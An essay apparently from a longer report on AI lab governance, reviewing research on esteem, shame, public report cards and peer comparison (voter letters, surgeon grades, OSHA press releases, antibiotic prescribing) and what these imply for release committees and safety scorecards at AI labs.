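Frank and Pettit suggest four ways to stop executives from arguing for exceptions too easily. One is to make such arguments shameful within the executives' own profession. Judges know that taking a bribe would end their careers, and auditors know the same about falsifying accounts. Meeting these standards doesn't require exceptional virtue, because they are the minimum for belonging to the profession. If AI had a similar standard, a research director who proposed hiding a failed test would lose the respect of researchers everywhere and struggle to find another job in the field. The remedy would have failed if a rival hired him the following month on a higher salary, or if researchers agreed that hiding results was shameful but disagreed about what counted as hiding them.

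Companies could also bring outsiders into committees that make important decisions. An executive may find it hard to argue for weaker safety standards in front of the people who would face the danger. Frank and Pettit cite a study of American federal appeals courts, in which panels of three judges were much less partisan when they included both Democratic and Republican appointees. It often made little difference which party had the majority. Frank and Pettit think the judges wanted to seem fair to a colleague from the other side. But that colleague can also publish a dissent, so esteem may not be the whole explanation.

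An AI lab could give an outside scientist a seat on the committee that approves releases, which would go further than embedding evaluators to test its models. She would need to see all the test results and hear the managers' arguments. Her presence would achieve nothing if the managers made the decision before the meeting, or if she came to depend so much on the lab's goodwill that she stopped asking awkward questions.

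Another remedy is to publish a committee's discussions after five to ten years, when they are less commercially sensitive. An executive might argue more carefully if he knew that his children would one day read what he said. AI changes so quickly that a lab could probably publish much sooner. It might deposit the minutes of every release meeting, including objections, with an outside body that would publish them two years later. The most likely problem is that people would leave their real views out of the minutes and make the decision by phone. A long delay might also do little to restrain someone who expected to be rich and retired by then, although Frank and Pettit point out that people in public office worry about how others will see them even after they die.

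The remaining remedy is a public promise so bold that breaking it would be disastrous for the company. An executive can't win his colleagues' approval by proposing something that might ruin them all, so the promise makes loyalty to the company a reason for caution. A lab could promise not to release any model above a stated level of danger until a named outside body had confirmed that the safeguards worked. This would fail if the lab could revise the danger level whenever it became inconvenient, or if the wording were too vague for anyone to tell whether the lab had broken the promise. Even a clear promise may not be enough, since Volkswagen had made public environmental commitments before its scandal, and Frank and Pettit could only hope that the damage to the company would frighten others.

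A determined leader can make these remedies easier to adopt. At Apple's shareholder meeting in 2014, an activist demanded that the company drop any social programme that reduced its profits. Tim Cook, the chief executive, replied that when Apple made its devices accessible to blind people, he didn't consider "the bloody ROI", meaning return on investment. Leaders like this may attract managers who share their values, and those managers then hire others like them. But Apple was the most profitable company in the world and could afford to be generous. Critics have also attacked it for working hard to minimise its taxes.

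### Cheap signals

Companies can also seek esteem without changing anything important. In the discussion published with the chapter, a participant named Fuerstein warned of a "sham" economy of esteem, in which large companies tell false stories about the good they do. A lab can also mislead people with true claims. It can announce that a famous scientist has joined its advisory board, even if the board never meets before a release, or publish a hundred pages of tests that its model was certain to pass.

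Observers can learn something from a lab's gesture only if a careless lab wouldn't make it too. Suppose any lab gains 5 from looking careful and loses 1 by setting up an advisory board. Careful and careless labs will both set one up, so observers learn nothing about a lab from seeing that it has a board. Now suppose a lab can let an outside body block its releases. A careful lab loses 2 by doing this, because the outsiders would rarely have reason to block anything, but a careless lab loses 10. Only careful labs will agree to it, so observers can reasonably admire them for it.

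Real observers don't always make this distinction. Columbia Business School describes an experiment by Burbano in which workers asked for 44 percent less pay for the same job after learning about the employer's social responsibility. Even purely self-interested workers preferred responsible employers. *Can companies pay less by doing good* offers survey evidence that workers took a message about responsibility as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. They may have been right, but a careless employer can send the same message.

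Easy gestures can also make a lab less safe. The staff who wrote the hundred pages could have spent that time on a test the model might have failed. And once every rival has an advisory board, a lab without one looks bad however careful it is, so it will probably set one up too.

Faking a claim is riskier when somebody is likely to check it. Chipotle's customers can't test its meat themselves, but its executives know that investigative reporters would be eager to catch the company lying and could send a burrito to a laboratory. Reporters have no similar way to check a safety test that an AI company ran and decided not to publish.

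## Controlled experiments on recognition, shame and professional identity

People who behave well in public may simply be good people, and a company that praises its careful staff may have hired careful people to begin with. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who has an audience, so a large difference in behaviour between people with an audience and people without one probably comes from the audience. Random assignment can also separate the effects of esteem and pay, which are hard to tell apart in an ordinary career.

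### An audience, with and without pay

In a Princeton laboratory, 161 undergraduates alternately pressed two keys for up to five minutes. Each pair of presses earned money for a charity, starting at one cent and falling to a hundredth of a cent. The experiment randomly varied which charity each student worked for, whether they earned the same amount for themselves, and whether they had to tell the others in the room afterwards how much they had given and received. The task was pointless in itself, so students had little reason to work at it except the charity, the money and what other people would think.

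When students believed that their peers approved of the charity, they pressed the following number of pairs on average:

| | Without pay | With pay |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 548 | 740 |
| In public | 822 | 702 |

An audience raised unpaid effort by half, and pay raised private effort by about a third, but students who had both did no better than students who had only one. Effort in public was 822 without pay and 702 with it. That difference could easily be chance, so pay may not have reduced public effort, but there is no sign that pay increased it.

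The researchers offered 26 other students up to $20 to press as fast as they could, and they averaged 1,290 pairs, so fatigue doesn't explain this result. Nor does being watched alone make people work harder. An audience made no significant difference to the unpaid effort of students working for the National Rifle Association, which most Princeton students disliked.

Each of the eight combinations of conditions had only about 20 students, so these effect sizes are rough. The researchers also ran a version at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology gym, where 151 people cycled for charity. Pay added more than half a mile to the average ride in a private room but nothing on the main floor. However, the researchers introduced pay only in the last weeks, so the paid cyclists may have differed from the unpaid ones in other ways.

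Other experiments have found crowding out of varying strength. Chao reported in 2017 that a charity's letters brought in fewer donors when they offered a thank-you gift. Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated this in 2024, according to *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues asked people whether they would put up with physical discomfort to raise money for charity. Larger donations and larger personal payments each made people more willing, but their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

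Of these experiments, only Chao's clearly found that a reward made people do less good. More often, the reward had less effect than its designers might have hoped. So a lab would probably get more for its money by paying for useful work that nobody sees than by paying researchers to report flaws in front of their colleagues.

The effect of a penalty seems to depend on who chooses it. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which people could contribute to a common fund or take advantage of others' contributions. A mild penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but it raised contributions considerably when the players had voted for it. In an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, heavy penalties made pairs of players work harder when the experimenters imposed them. But when the penalties were chosen by someone who had seen how the players behaved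 in an earlier round, players who had worked hard took them as a sign that their partner had been slacking, and worked less.

### Telling the neighbours

Voting takes more effort than pressing keys, and it has consequences outside a laboratory. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) studied 180,002 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary election. Each of four letters went to about 20,000 households, and the rest received none. All four urged people to do their civic duty, and three added some form of scrutiny.

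| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% |
| The household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The household's record and its neighbours' records | 37.8% |

The last two letters also warned that an updated list would follow after the election. Showing people their neighbours' records raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, about as much as a canvasser at the door, and each extra vote cost only $1.93. But about 70 of every 100 people would not have voted without a letter, and the threat of exposure got only about eight of those 70 to the polls.

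Publicity also seemed to avoid the problem with pay. It affected regular and occasional voters about equally, so there was no sign that it weakened regular voters' sense of duty. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that people who received the neighbours letter were still more likely to vote in a primary two years later, though not in the presidential election that November.

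The effect was much smaller in a more important election. *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar letter in Wisconsin in 2012, when voters were deciding whether to remove their governor. Both sides were spending heavily, and 65.4 percent of people who did not receive the letter voted. The letter raised turnout by only 1.0 percentage point, partly because many recipients were almost certain to vote anyway. Even among people with a 40 to 60 percent chance of voting, the gain was 3.6 points.

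A trial on 1.96 million people in 17 states supports the Wisconsin results. *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) reports that a milder letter, which compared recipients' own voting records with typical turnout in their state, raised turnout by 0.7 percentage points. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* found that the effects of letters, calls, texts and visits were 33 to 76 percent smaller in high-profile elections.

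The decision to release a major AI model is more like the Wisconsin election than the Michigan one. Everyone involved already knows it matters, and many people are pressing them to decide one way or the other. A little more scrutiny may therefore affect that decision less than it would affect neglected work such as recording minor incidents.

People also resent exposure. The Wisconsin letters provoked 2,162 emails and other messages, about one for every 300 households, and the organisation's staff couldn't keep up. Unlike voters, who can do little more than complain, engineers angered by exposure can also leave or stop recording their mistakes.

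### Awards and public counters

Praise is less likely to provoke this kind of anger. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested an award on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many new editors soon after they joined. Each month, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and other unsuitable accounts, then randomly chose 150 of the roughly 370 remaining newcomers to receive the award. Winners received a picture of an edelweiss on their Wikipedia page, and their names appeared on a public list.

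The experiment covered 4,007 editors over 11 months. In the month after the award, 42 percent of winners were active, compared with 35 percent of editors who did not receive it. Counting only work on articles, the figures were 36 and 32 percent. Winners were also more likely to take on tedious coordination and maintenance work, and were still more likely to be active a year later.

The award carried no money and, because most editors use pseudonyms, was of little use for finding a job. The experiment is therefore one of the cleanest tests of the effect of esteem separate from that of reputation. But the award may also have worked by making newcomers feel that they belonged, and Gallus measured whether they came back, not the quality of their work.

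The design would also be difficult to copy in a lab. Editors who didn't win were unlikely to know the award existed, and nobody knew that the winners had been chosen at random. Gallus did not randomise the higher levels of the award, because earlier winners would have noticed being passed over and might have been discouraged. In a team of 20 safety researchers, everyone would know who had not won. A secret award would avoid this problem but might not motivate anyone. Gallus cites a study by Lacetera and Macis in which medals encouraged blood donation only if the organisers awarded them publicly.

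Software developers respond to public recognition too, though not always usefully. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, used to show on each person's profile how many days in a row they had contributed. In 2016 it removed the counter without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) found that long streaks then became rarer, weekend work fell, and developers had fewer days with exactly one contribution. Some had apparently been making a token contribution each day to keep their streak going.

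GitHub removed the counter for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment, and something else might have changed at the same time. But the drop in single-contribution days is what one would expect if people had been contributing to raise the counter. If a lab displayed the number of safety tests each researcher had run, it would probably get more tests, including some unnecessary ones.

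### Comparing doctors with the best of their peers

Antibiotics don't cure colds, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large American trial, suggests that many of these doctors already know the guidelines, in which case more teaching would do little good. The trial is a closer parallel to AI labs than it first appears, because AI researchers who skip a test usually know they are supposed to run it.

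According to EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*, the trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Researchers randomly chose which of three measures, if any, each practice would adopt. One was a computer prompt that suggested alternatives to antibiotics. Another required clinicians to type a reason for the prescription into the patient's record. The third was a regular email that told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", meaning those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

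Meeker and colleagues (2016) found that over 18 months, practices with none of the measures cut unnecessary prescribing from 24.1 to 13.1 percent of the relevant visits. Practices with peer comparison went from 19.9 to 3.7 percent, and those with written reasons from 23.2 to 5.2 percent. After adjustment, peer comparison accounted for a fall of about 5 percentage points and written reasons for about 7. The computer prompt had no statistically clear effect.

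The emails were private, unlike public report cards on surgeons, so clinicians did not risk losing patients because of a bad one. They may have cared what the senders thought, or disliked learning that they were doing worse than their peers. The written reasons, however, were visible to anyone who later opened the patient's record.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that unnecessary prescribing rose again in the year after the measures ended, and that only the peer-comparison group still had a significantly lower rate than the controls. Perhaps the peer-comparison emails had changed clinicians' idea of normal practice, while the requirement to give a reason for prescribing affected them only while it was in force.

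The large improvement in practices with no measures is a warning to anyone who studies labs. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, which describes a smaller pilot trial, reports an even more striking result. Unnecessary prescribing for the clearest cases fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, yet none of the three measures had a significant effect on it. All the clinicians had taken a short course first, and they knew they were in a study. If a lab introduced peer comparison and its safety record improved this much, its managers would almost certainly credit peer comparison.

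Results elsewhere are mixed. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviewed seven randomised trials that compared doctors with their peers. Four found an improvement, though one of these combined the comparison with another measure. Another used a letter that also contained advice and came from a prominent person, so nobody could tell which part had worked.

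### Reminding people of their profession

All these experiments changed who was watching or what people knew about others. Professional identity might affect people even when nobody is watching, if remembering that they are engineers or doctors makes them apply their profession's standards.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered questions about their jobs, and others about subjects such as how much television they watched. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew which result would win each time, and a winning toss was worth up to $20. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but an honest group should win about half of its tosses.

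The employees who had answered questions about topics such as television reported winning 51.6 percent of the time, close to what honest people would report. Those who had just thought about their jobs reported 58.2 percent, or about two extra wins for every three people. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect. The bankers who were reminded of their jobs also agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success. Their professional identity may have brought to mind a reference group that admired money more than honesty.

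Later attempts to repeat the finding failed. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, ran the experiment with almost 1,300 people in several countries, including several hundred bank employees, and the reminder did not make bankers significantly more dishonest. The first result may have been a fluke, or the first bank may have had an unusually bad culture. Banks with something to hide may also have been less willing to take part in the later study. Whatever the explanation, the original experiment is weak evidence about bankers in general, and weaker evidence about AI researchers.

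Reminding medical students of their profession had a better effect for patients, but not for those paying for the treatment. In *Professional Norms and Physician Behavior*, Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2015) asked students to choose treatments that affected their own profit, the patient's benefit and the payer's cost. Students who had seen a text based on the Hippocratic oath cared less about their own profit and more about the patient. They also cared less about efficiency, so they were more willing to give a patient a small benefit at a large cost to the payer.

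The participants were students making simplified choices shortly after reading the text, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a hospital. But the result points to a danger in copying medicine, because a professional identity centred on loyal service to the customer could make an engineer less selfish without protecting outsiders any better, and outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

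### Codes, oaths and signatures

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, tells its members in its code of ethics to put the public good first. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether seeing the code changed people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about difficult decisions at work, and showed the code to some of them. Those who saw it did not make detectably different decisions from those who didn't.

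The experiment can't rule out a small effect, and fictional dilemmas are easier to answer well than real ones. It also tested only the effect of reading a code. A code might matter more if developers had worked with it since the start of their careers, expected colleagues to know it, and could lose their jobs for breaking it. Still, a lab that emails its staff a list of principles is doing roughly what McNamara and colleagues did, and should expect roughly the same result.

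Advice about a particular task may work better. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately troubling dataset and asked them to think aloud. Eleven also received a datasheet, a document describing where the data came from and what it contains. Those eleven mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the other twelve. The sample was very small and noticing a problem does not mean fixing it, but the participants were people who build AI systems.

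The evidence on signatures has held up less well. In 2012 Shu and colleagues reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people were more honest on a form if they signed a promise of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published six experiments that failed to find the effect. The next year the blog Data Colada published evidence that data had been fabricated for one of the original experiments, on the mileage that drivers reported to an insurance company. The journal then retracted the 2012 paper. That paper shares an author with the small key-pressing experiment at Princeton, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the Princeton result.

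The evidence for oaths has held up better than the evidence for the signature trick. Zickfeld and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in a game where they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. Experts were poor at predicting which would work best, so anyone who wants AI developers to swear an oath should test several versions first. The participants also took their oath just before they had a chance to cheat, whereas a researcher who swore one at graduation might not face a serious temptation for ten years.

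### What carries over to an AI lab

In nearly all these experiments, people agreed on what good behaviour was. For example, they agreed that voting is better than not voting, and a guideline defined which antibiotic prescriptions were unnecessary. There is no comparable guideline for how many more weeks to test a new model, so publicity could make research directors more anxious without making them more careful.

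The good behaviour also required little sacrifice. People typed for a few minutes, went to the polls or reported a coin toss honestly. An intervention that gets people to vote may not persuade somebody to risk a promotion. But information about peers can sometimes affect a serious decision. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott in Saudi Arabia, where men greatly underestimated how many other men approved of wives working outside the home. When the researchers corrected this mistake, more of the men let their own wives work. Many of those men were probably close to agreeing already, and only needed to know that others would not look down on them.

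Participants in these experiments also did not have to persuade a committee, so the findings apply better to work that one person or a small team controls, such as reporting flaws, answering outside testers' questions, and running tests a lab has already promised.

For this kind of work, the most promising measure to copy is requiring researchers who skip a planned test to explain why in a written record that other teams can read. This takes little time and exposes people only when they depart from what the lab has agreed. The antibiotic trial suggests that the lab would have to keep the requirement in place, because the benefit may fade once the requirement ends.

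Peer comparison could help too, if the lab chose the comparison carefully. Gallus cites evidence from Chen and colleagues that people who learn they have contributed more than average may decide they have done enough. Comparing teams with the best teams, as in the antibiotic trial, gives fewer of them a reason to think so. But a team could improve its score by choosing easier tests, which a doctor treating a cold can't do as easily.

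A large lab could test these ideas properly by choosing half of its teams at random to receive a monthly comparison and asking outside experts to judge a sample of every team's work, without telling the experts which teams had received it. The experts would need to judge the quality of the teams' tests as well as count them. Teams would talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the teams without the comparison, and the trial would underestimate it. The trial would also provide little evidence about release decisions, because a lab makes too few of them to randomise.

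## Published performance records: surgeons, hospitals and workplace safety

Governments and employers' groups have published the safety records of surgeons, hospitals and workplaces, and several researchers have measured what happened next. It is hard to tell whether a surgeon with a bad grade responds to the loss of respect or to the loss of patients.

### News that patients ignored

In May 1998 Pennsylvania released its first widely available report card on surgeons who perform heart bypass operations. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used it to compare the effects of financial and non-financial motives.

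Before the report card, a surgeon knew roughly what share of her patients died. She didn't know how many of them an average surgeon would have lost. The report card told her, by adjusting for how ill her patients were:

adjusted death rate = (actual rate ÷ expected rate) × state average.

Suppose a surgeon loses 4 percent of her patients in a state where the average is 3.4 percent. She thinks her rate is reasonable because her patients seem very ill. If an average surgeon would have lost 2 percent of them, her adjusted rate is (4 ÷ 2) × 3.4 = 6.8 percent, and she is much worse than she thought. If an average surgeon would have lost 8 percent, her adjusted rate is 1.7 percent, and she is very good. Kolstad used the gap between the actual and adjusted rates to measure how much new information each surgeon received.

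Similarly, staff at a New York hospital that already reviewed its cases carefully learned from its report card that they had overestimated how ill their patients were, so the hospital's results were worse than they looked. The staff investigated and changed their methods, and the adjusted death rate fell.

A surgeon who cared only about money would respond to this news only if it affected how many patients she got. In Pennsylvania, surgeons who got unexpectedly bad news did not lose noticeably more patients than the others, but they improved more. Those with the worst surprises cut their adjusted death rate by about 0.9 percentage points more than surgeons who learned little new. Surgeons who got very good news also seemed to improve more, but most of that effect disappeared once Kolstad allowed for their earlier death rates.

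Kolstad then estimated how much money each surgeon had at stake. He modelled how patients chose surgeons, using distance, quality and how ill the patient was, and predicted how many patients each surgeon would have with and without the report card. A mediocre surgeon with excellent rivals nearby had more to lose than one with no rivals. Surgeons with more at stake did improve more, but not by much. The model predicts these average falls in the death rate between 1994–95 and 2000:

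| What surgeons respond to | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither money nor news | 0.07 |
| Money only | 0.19 |
| News only | 0.52 |

Money therefore accounts for an extra fall of 0.12 points and news for an extra 0.45, which is about four times as much.

That ratio depends on the small sums involved. Surgeons who stood to gain patients could expect about 2.5 more operations a quarter, on top of an average of 30. The extra operations were worth about $69,000 a year, of which the surgeon would have kept perhaps a third. An AI lab that delays a model may give up billions of dollars, so we shouldn't expect professional pride to outweigh profit four to one there.

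The result also covers only surgeons who were in the data both before and after the report card. Of the surgeons in the worst fifth in 1995, 63 percent were gone by 2000. Kolstad adds that doctors may respond unusually strongly to comparisons because they have competed for grades since before medical school.

### Does anyone have to be watching?

Kolstad calls every motive other than money "intrinsic", and he acknowledges that this includes both a surgeon's private wish to do well and a wish to rank above other people. Only the second is close to esteem. If a surgeon would have worked just as hard to improve when only she could see her report card, she was trying to meet her own standard.

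One of his tests hints that colleagues mattered. For each extra percentage point by which a surgeon's death rate exceeded that of the best surgeon at her hospital, she improved by about 0.3 points more. But she may have used the best surgeon's results to learn what was possible, without caring what he thought of her. To separate these two explanations, a study would have to give some surgeons their results privately and make other surgeons' results public.

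*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared hospitals whose results were made public with hospitals that received their results privately or not at all. In 2001 a group of employers in Wisconsin published a report on deaths and complications at 24 hospitals in the local newspaper and sent copies to employees' homes. The researchers randomly divided the state's other general hospitals into a group that received its own results privately and a group that received nothing. About nine months later they asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve.

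| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement efforts in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The hospitals thought bleeding after birth was a major cause of their low maternity scores. Low-scoring hospitals in the private group had the same information about their own performance as those in the public group, but most did nothing about the bleeding.

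Hospitals that scored poorly in the public report expected it to hurt their public image but not to reduce their market share. This is some of the best evidence that organisations will work to avoid disesteem even when they don't expect to lose business. But the evidence comes from surveys, and hospital directors may be reluctant to admit that they worry about revenue.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers did not choose the 24 public hospitals at random, and those hospitals had dealt with the employers' group before. The second row of the table covers only 34 hospitals, and all the figures are the hospitals' own accounts of what they were doing. The private reports also contained less information about how other hospitals had performed, so the public hospitals had both a larger audience and a better idea of how they compared with others. Either could explain the difference.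 In the antibiotic trial, private emails comparing doctors with the best of their peers were enough to change prescribing.

*Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that care improved in the area the public report covered, and consumer surveys suggested that the report had affected hospitals' reputations.

Public grading also angered hospitals. Staff at the 24 publicly graded Wisconsin hospitals rated the report less valid than staff elsewhere did, and those with the worst maternity scores were the most hostile. Yet the hospitals that complained the most were also doing the most to improve. An AI lab with a bad grade will probably attack the grading too, but that alone wouldn't mean the grade had failed.

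### Better scores, worse care

Report cards on surgeons have also hurt patients, at least in the short run, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), which studied an earlier round of them in New York and Pennsylvania.

A surgeon can see things about a patient that the risk-adjustment formula leaves out. Suppose the formula predicts that 5 percent of diabetic patients will die, but a surgeon can tell which of them have a 2 percent risk and which have an 8 percent risk. Her adjusted death rate will be 40 percent of the state average (2 ÷ 5) if she operates only on the lower-risk patients, and 160 percent (8 ÷ 5) if she operates only on the higher-risk ones. The second rate is four times the first, even though she is just as good at surgery.

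Even a formula that adjusts correctly for patients' risk on average may not remove the temptation to avoid risky patients. A few unlucky deaths can hurt a surgeon's reputation much more than a few lucky survivals help it, so a cautious surgeon has reason to turn risky patients away. Weak surgeons have an extra reason, because healthy patients tend to do well with any surgeon, which makes it hard to tell good surgeons from bad ones.

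To test whether surgeons did this, Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They used hospital spending in the previous year as one measure of how ill patients were. After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4 to 5 percent healthier relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients, whom surgeons could not select, did not.

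The researchers also followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation. This matters because deaths among bypass patients can fall while deaths among people who need a bypass rise. More heart attack patients had bypasses after the report cards, but all of the increase was among less ill patients. Patients also waited longer for treatment. Some very ill patients benefited, because the report cards seem to have steered them towards teaching hospitals. But overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially that of the sickest.

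In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Many surgeons hated the report cards, so some may have exaggerated the harm.

This seems to contradict Kolstad, who checked for the same problem. He found that surgeons with the worst surprises started seeing fewer patients with certain conditions that the formula ignored, but that this could explain only about 5 percent of their improvement. His test compares surgeons with one another, though, so it would miss a change that they all made together. He also studied a later report card with a different formula. Publicity may well have made surgeons better at operating and also less willing to operate on the people who needed them most.

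Publishing performance records may lead surgeons both to improve their care and to select their patients, or it may do neither. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), Chen and Meinecke found that surgeons did both when report cards were public.

### Companies nobody named

Report cards cover everyone, but a regulator can also publicise only the worst offenders in the hope of deterring others. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cut-off, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. The releases went to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

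Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around factories fined just above the cut-off with what happened around those fined just below it. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cut-off, so employers could not aim to stay just below it, and Johnson found no sign that fines bunched there. The comparison is therefore almost as good as an experiment.

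He looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. In an earlier version of the study, from 2017, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years near workplaces with fines just above the cut-off than near those just below it. But OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. An actual press release therefore reduced violations by about 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or 1.7 per inspection. Similar workplaces near those just below the cut-off averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a fall of 73 percent.

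Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve, as one would expect if managers were reacting to news about businesses like their own. Johnson also repeated the analysis with false cut-offs and found no effect. Serious accidents fell too, but they were so rare that this estimate is much less certain.

Johnson calculated that one OSHA press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles, and violations at those workplaces were 30 percent lower. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by between 28 and 48 percent. At 48 percent, matching the effect of the press release would take 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or roughly 200 inspections.

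Press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to publicise without an inspection. The calculation also leaves out any deterrent effect that an unpublicised inspection has on neighbouring workplaces.

The study is weaker evidence that esteem affects behaviour than its title suggests. Press releases worked where unions were strong and had no detectable effect where they were weak. If managers had mainly feared being thought careless, the releases should have worked in both places. Johnson concludes that managers feared what workers would do with the information, such as demanding safer conditions or higher pay. The simplest reading is that shaming worked where somebody had the power to impose consequences, although areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, and perhaps managers there care more about workers' good opinion.

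Public criticism may also affect executives personally. Michaels told Safety+Health that after he publicly criticised DuPont over the deaths of four workers at a Texas plant, the company's chief executive came to see him. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before him, doubts that press releases have much long-term effect, though Johnson found that the improvement lasted for all three years he studied. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with 100 minor violations and a small fine would never have appeared in a press release.

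### What a scorecard for AI labs would need

Outside groups already grade AI labs on safety. The medical and workplace records suggest the conditions under which such grades are likely to help, and AI safety meets only some of them.

Deaths in surgery and violations in factories are easy to count, but AI labs have no equivalent record for the disasters that worry people most, because those haven't happened. A grader can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised and published the results on time, and count how many days it took to fix a reported flaw. These measures are useful, but they track diligence, and a diligent lab could still build something catastrophic. There are also very few labs, and each may release only a handful of major models in a year, compared with an average of 240 operations per surgeon before the report card in Kolstad's data. With so few releases, chance could easily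 determine a lab's score.

The facts in these studies also came from someone other than the people being graded, or at least from records they kept for other purposes. Pennsylvania used hospital data, and OSHA sent inspectors. AI labs, by contrast, write most of the documents on which outsiders judge them. Regulators in California and Europe can now see more, but most of that extra information isn't available to groups that want to publish a scorecard. AI safety therefore meets this condition for some regulators, but hardly at all for the public.

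People also have to be able to improve what the grade measures. When Wisconsin published records for groups of doctors, the doctors said they could act on some of the measures but not all, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Similarly, any AI lab could answer outside testers faster or explain in writing why it skipped a test, but no lab can yet prove that a very capable model will never deceive its users. A bad grade for failing to prove this would shame every lab equally and change little.

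Hibbard and colleagues thought that a report should be easy to read, reach a wide audience, and come with a warning that another would follow. AI scorecards can do all of this. Kolstad suggests also giving professionals more technical detail, since they may be the readers who respond. A grader can publish a simple ranking for the public and a long technical appendix for the researchers whose respect the labs want. Labs have few unions that could use an embarrassing score to demand changes, but their best researchers are hard to replace and can threaten to leave, which might have a similar effect.

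AI safety most clearly fails the condition that the measure should be hard to game. A lab can choose easy tests, train a model on questions like those it expects, or stop looking for a danger it would have to report. If a scorecard counts the incidents that labs disclose, the lab that searches hardest will look the most dangerous. Dranove and colleagues detected the surgeons' gaming by following every heart attack patient instead of only those who had operations. A scorecard could similarly cover every large model a lab trains, including those it uses only internally. Outsiders could also choose some of the tests after the model is finished.

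## Case histories from engineering and physics

A surgeon with a bad report card can improve her work without defying anyone, but engineers sometimes have to tell a client or employer that something it badly wants is dangerous, with lives and their own careers at stake. Inquiries and personal accounts describe a few of these occasions almost hour by hour. They show who knew about the danger and whose respect those people stood to lose, but no single case can show what would have happened if they had cared less about esteem.

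### Rings, codes and licences

On August 29, 1907, a half-built bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec City collapsed, killing 75 workers, or 76 by some counts. Steel members had been bowing for weeks. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that Norman McLure, the site inspector, was convinced they had bent after installation. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, thought the damage was older or came from knocks during construction. In two weeks the bow in one member grew from 19 to 57 millimetres. Cooper ordered work to stop on the day of the collapse, but the order came a few hours too late.

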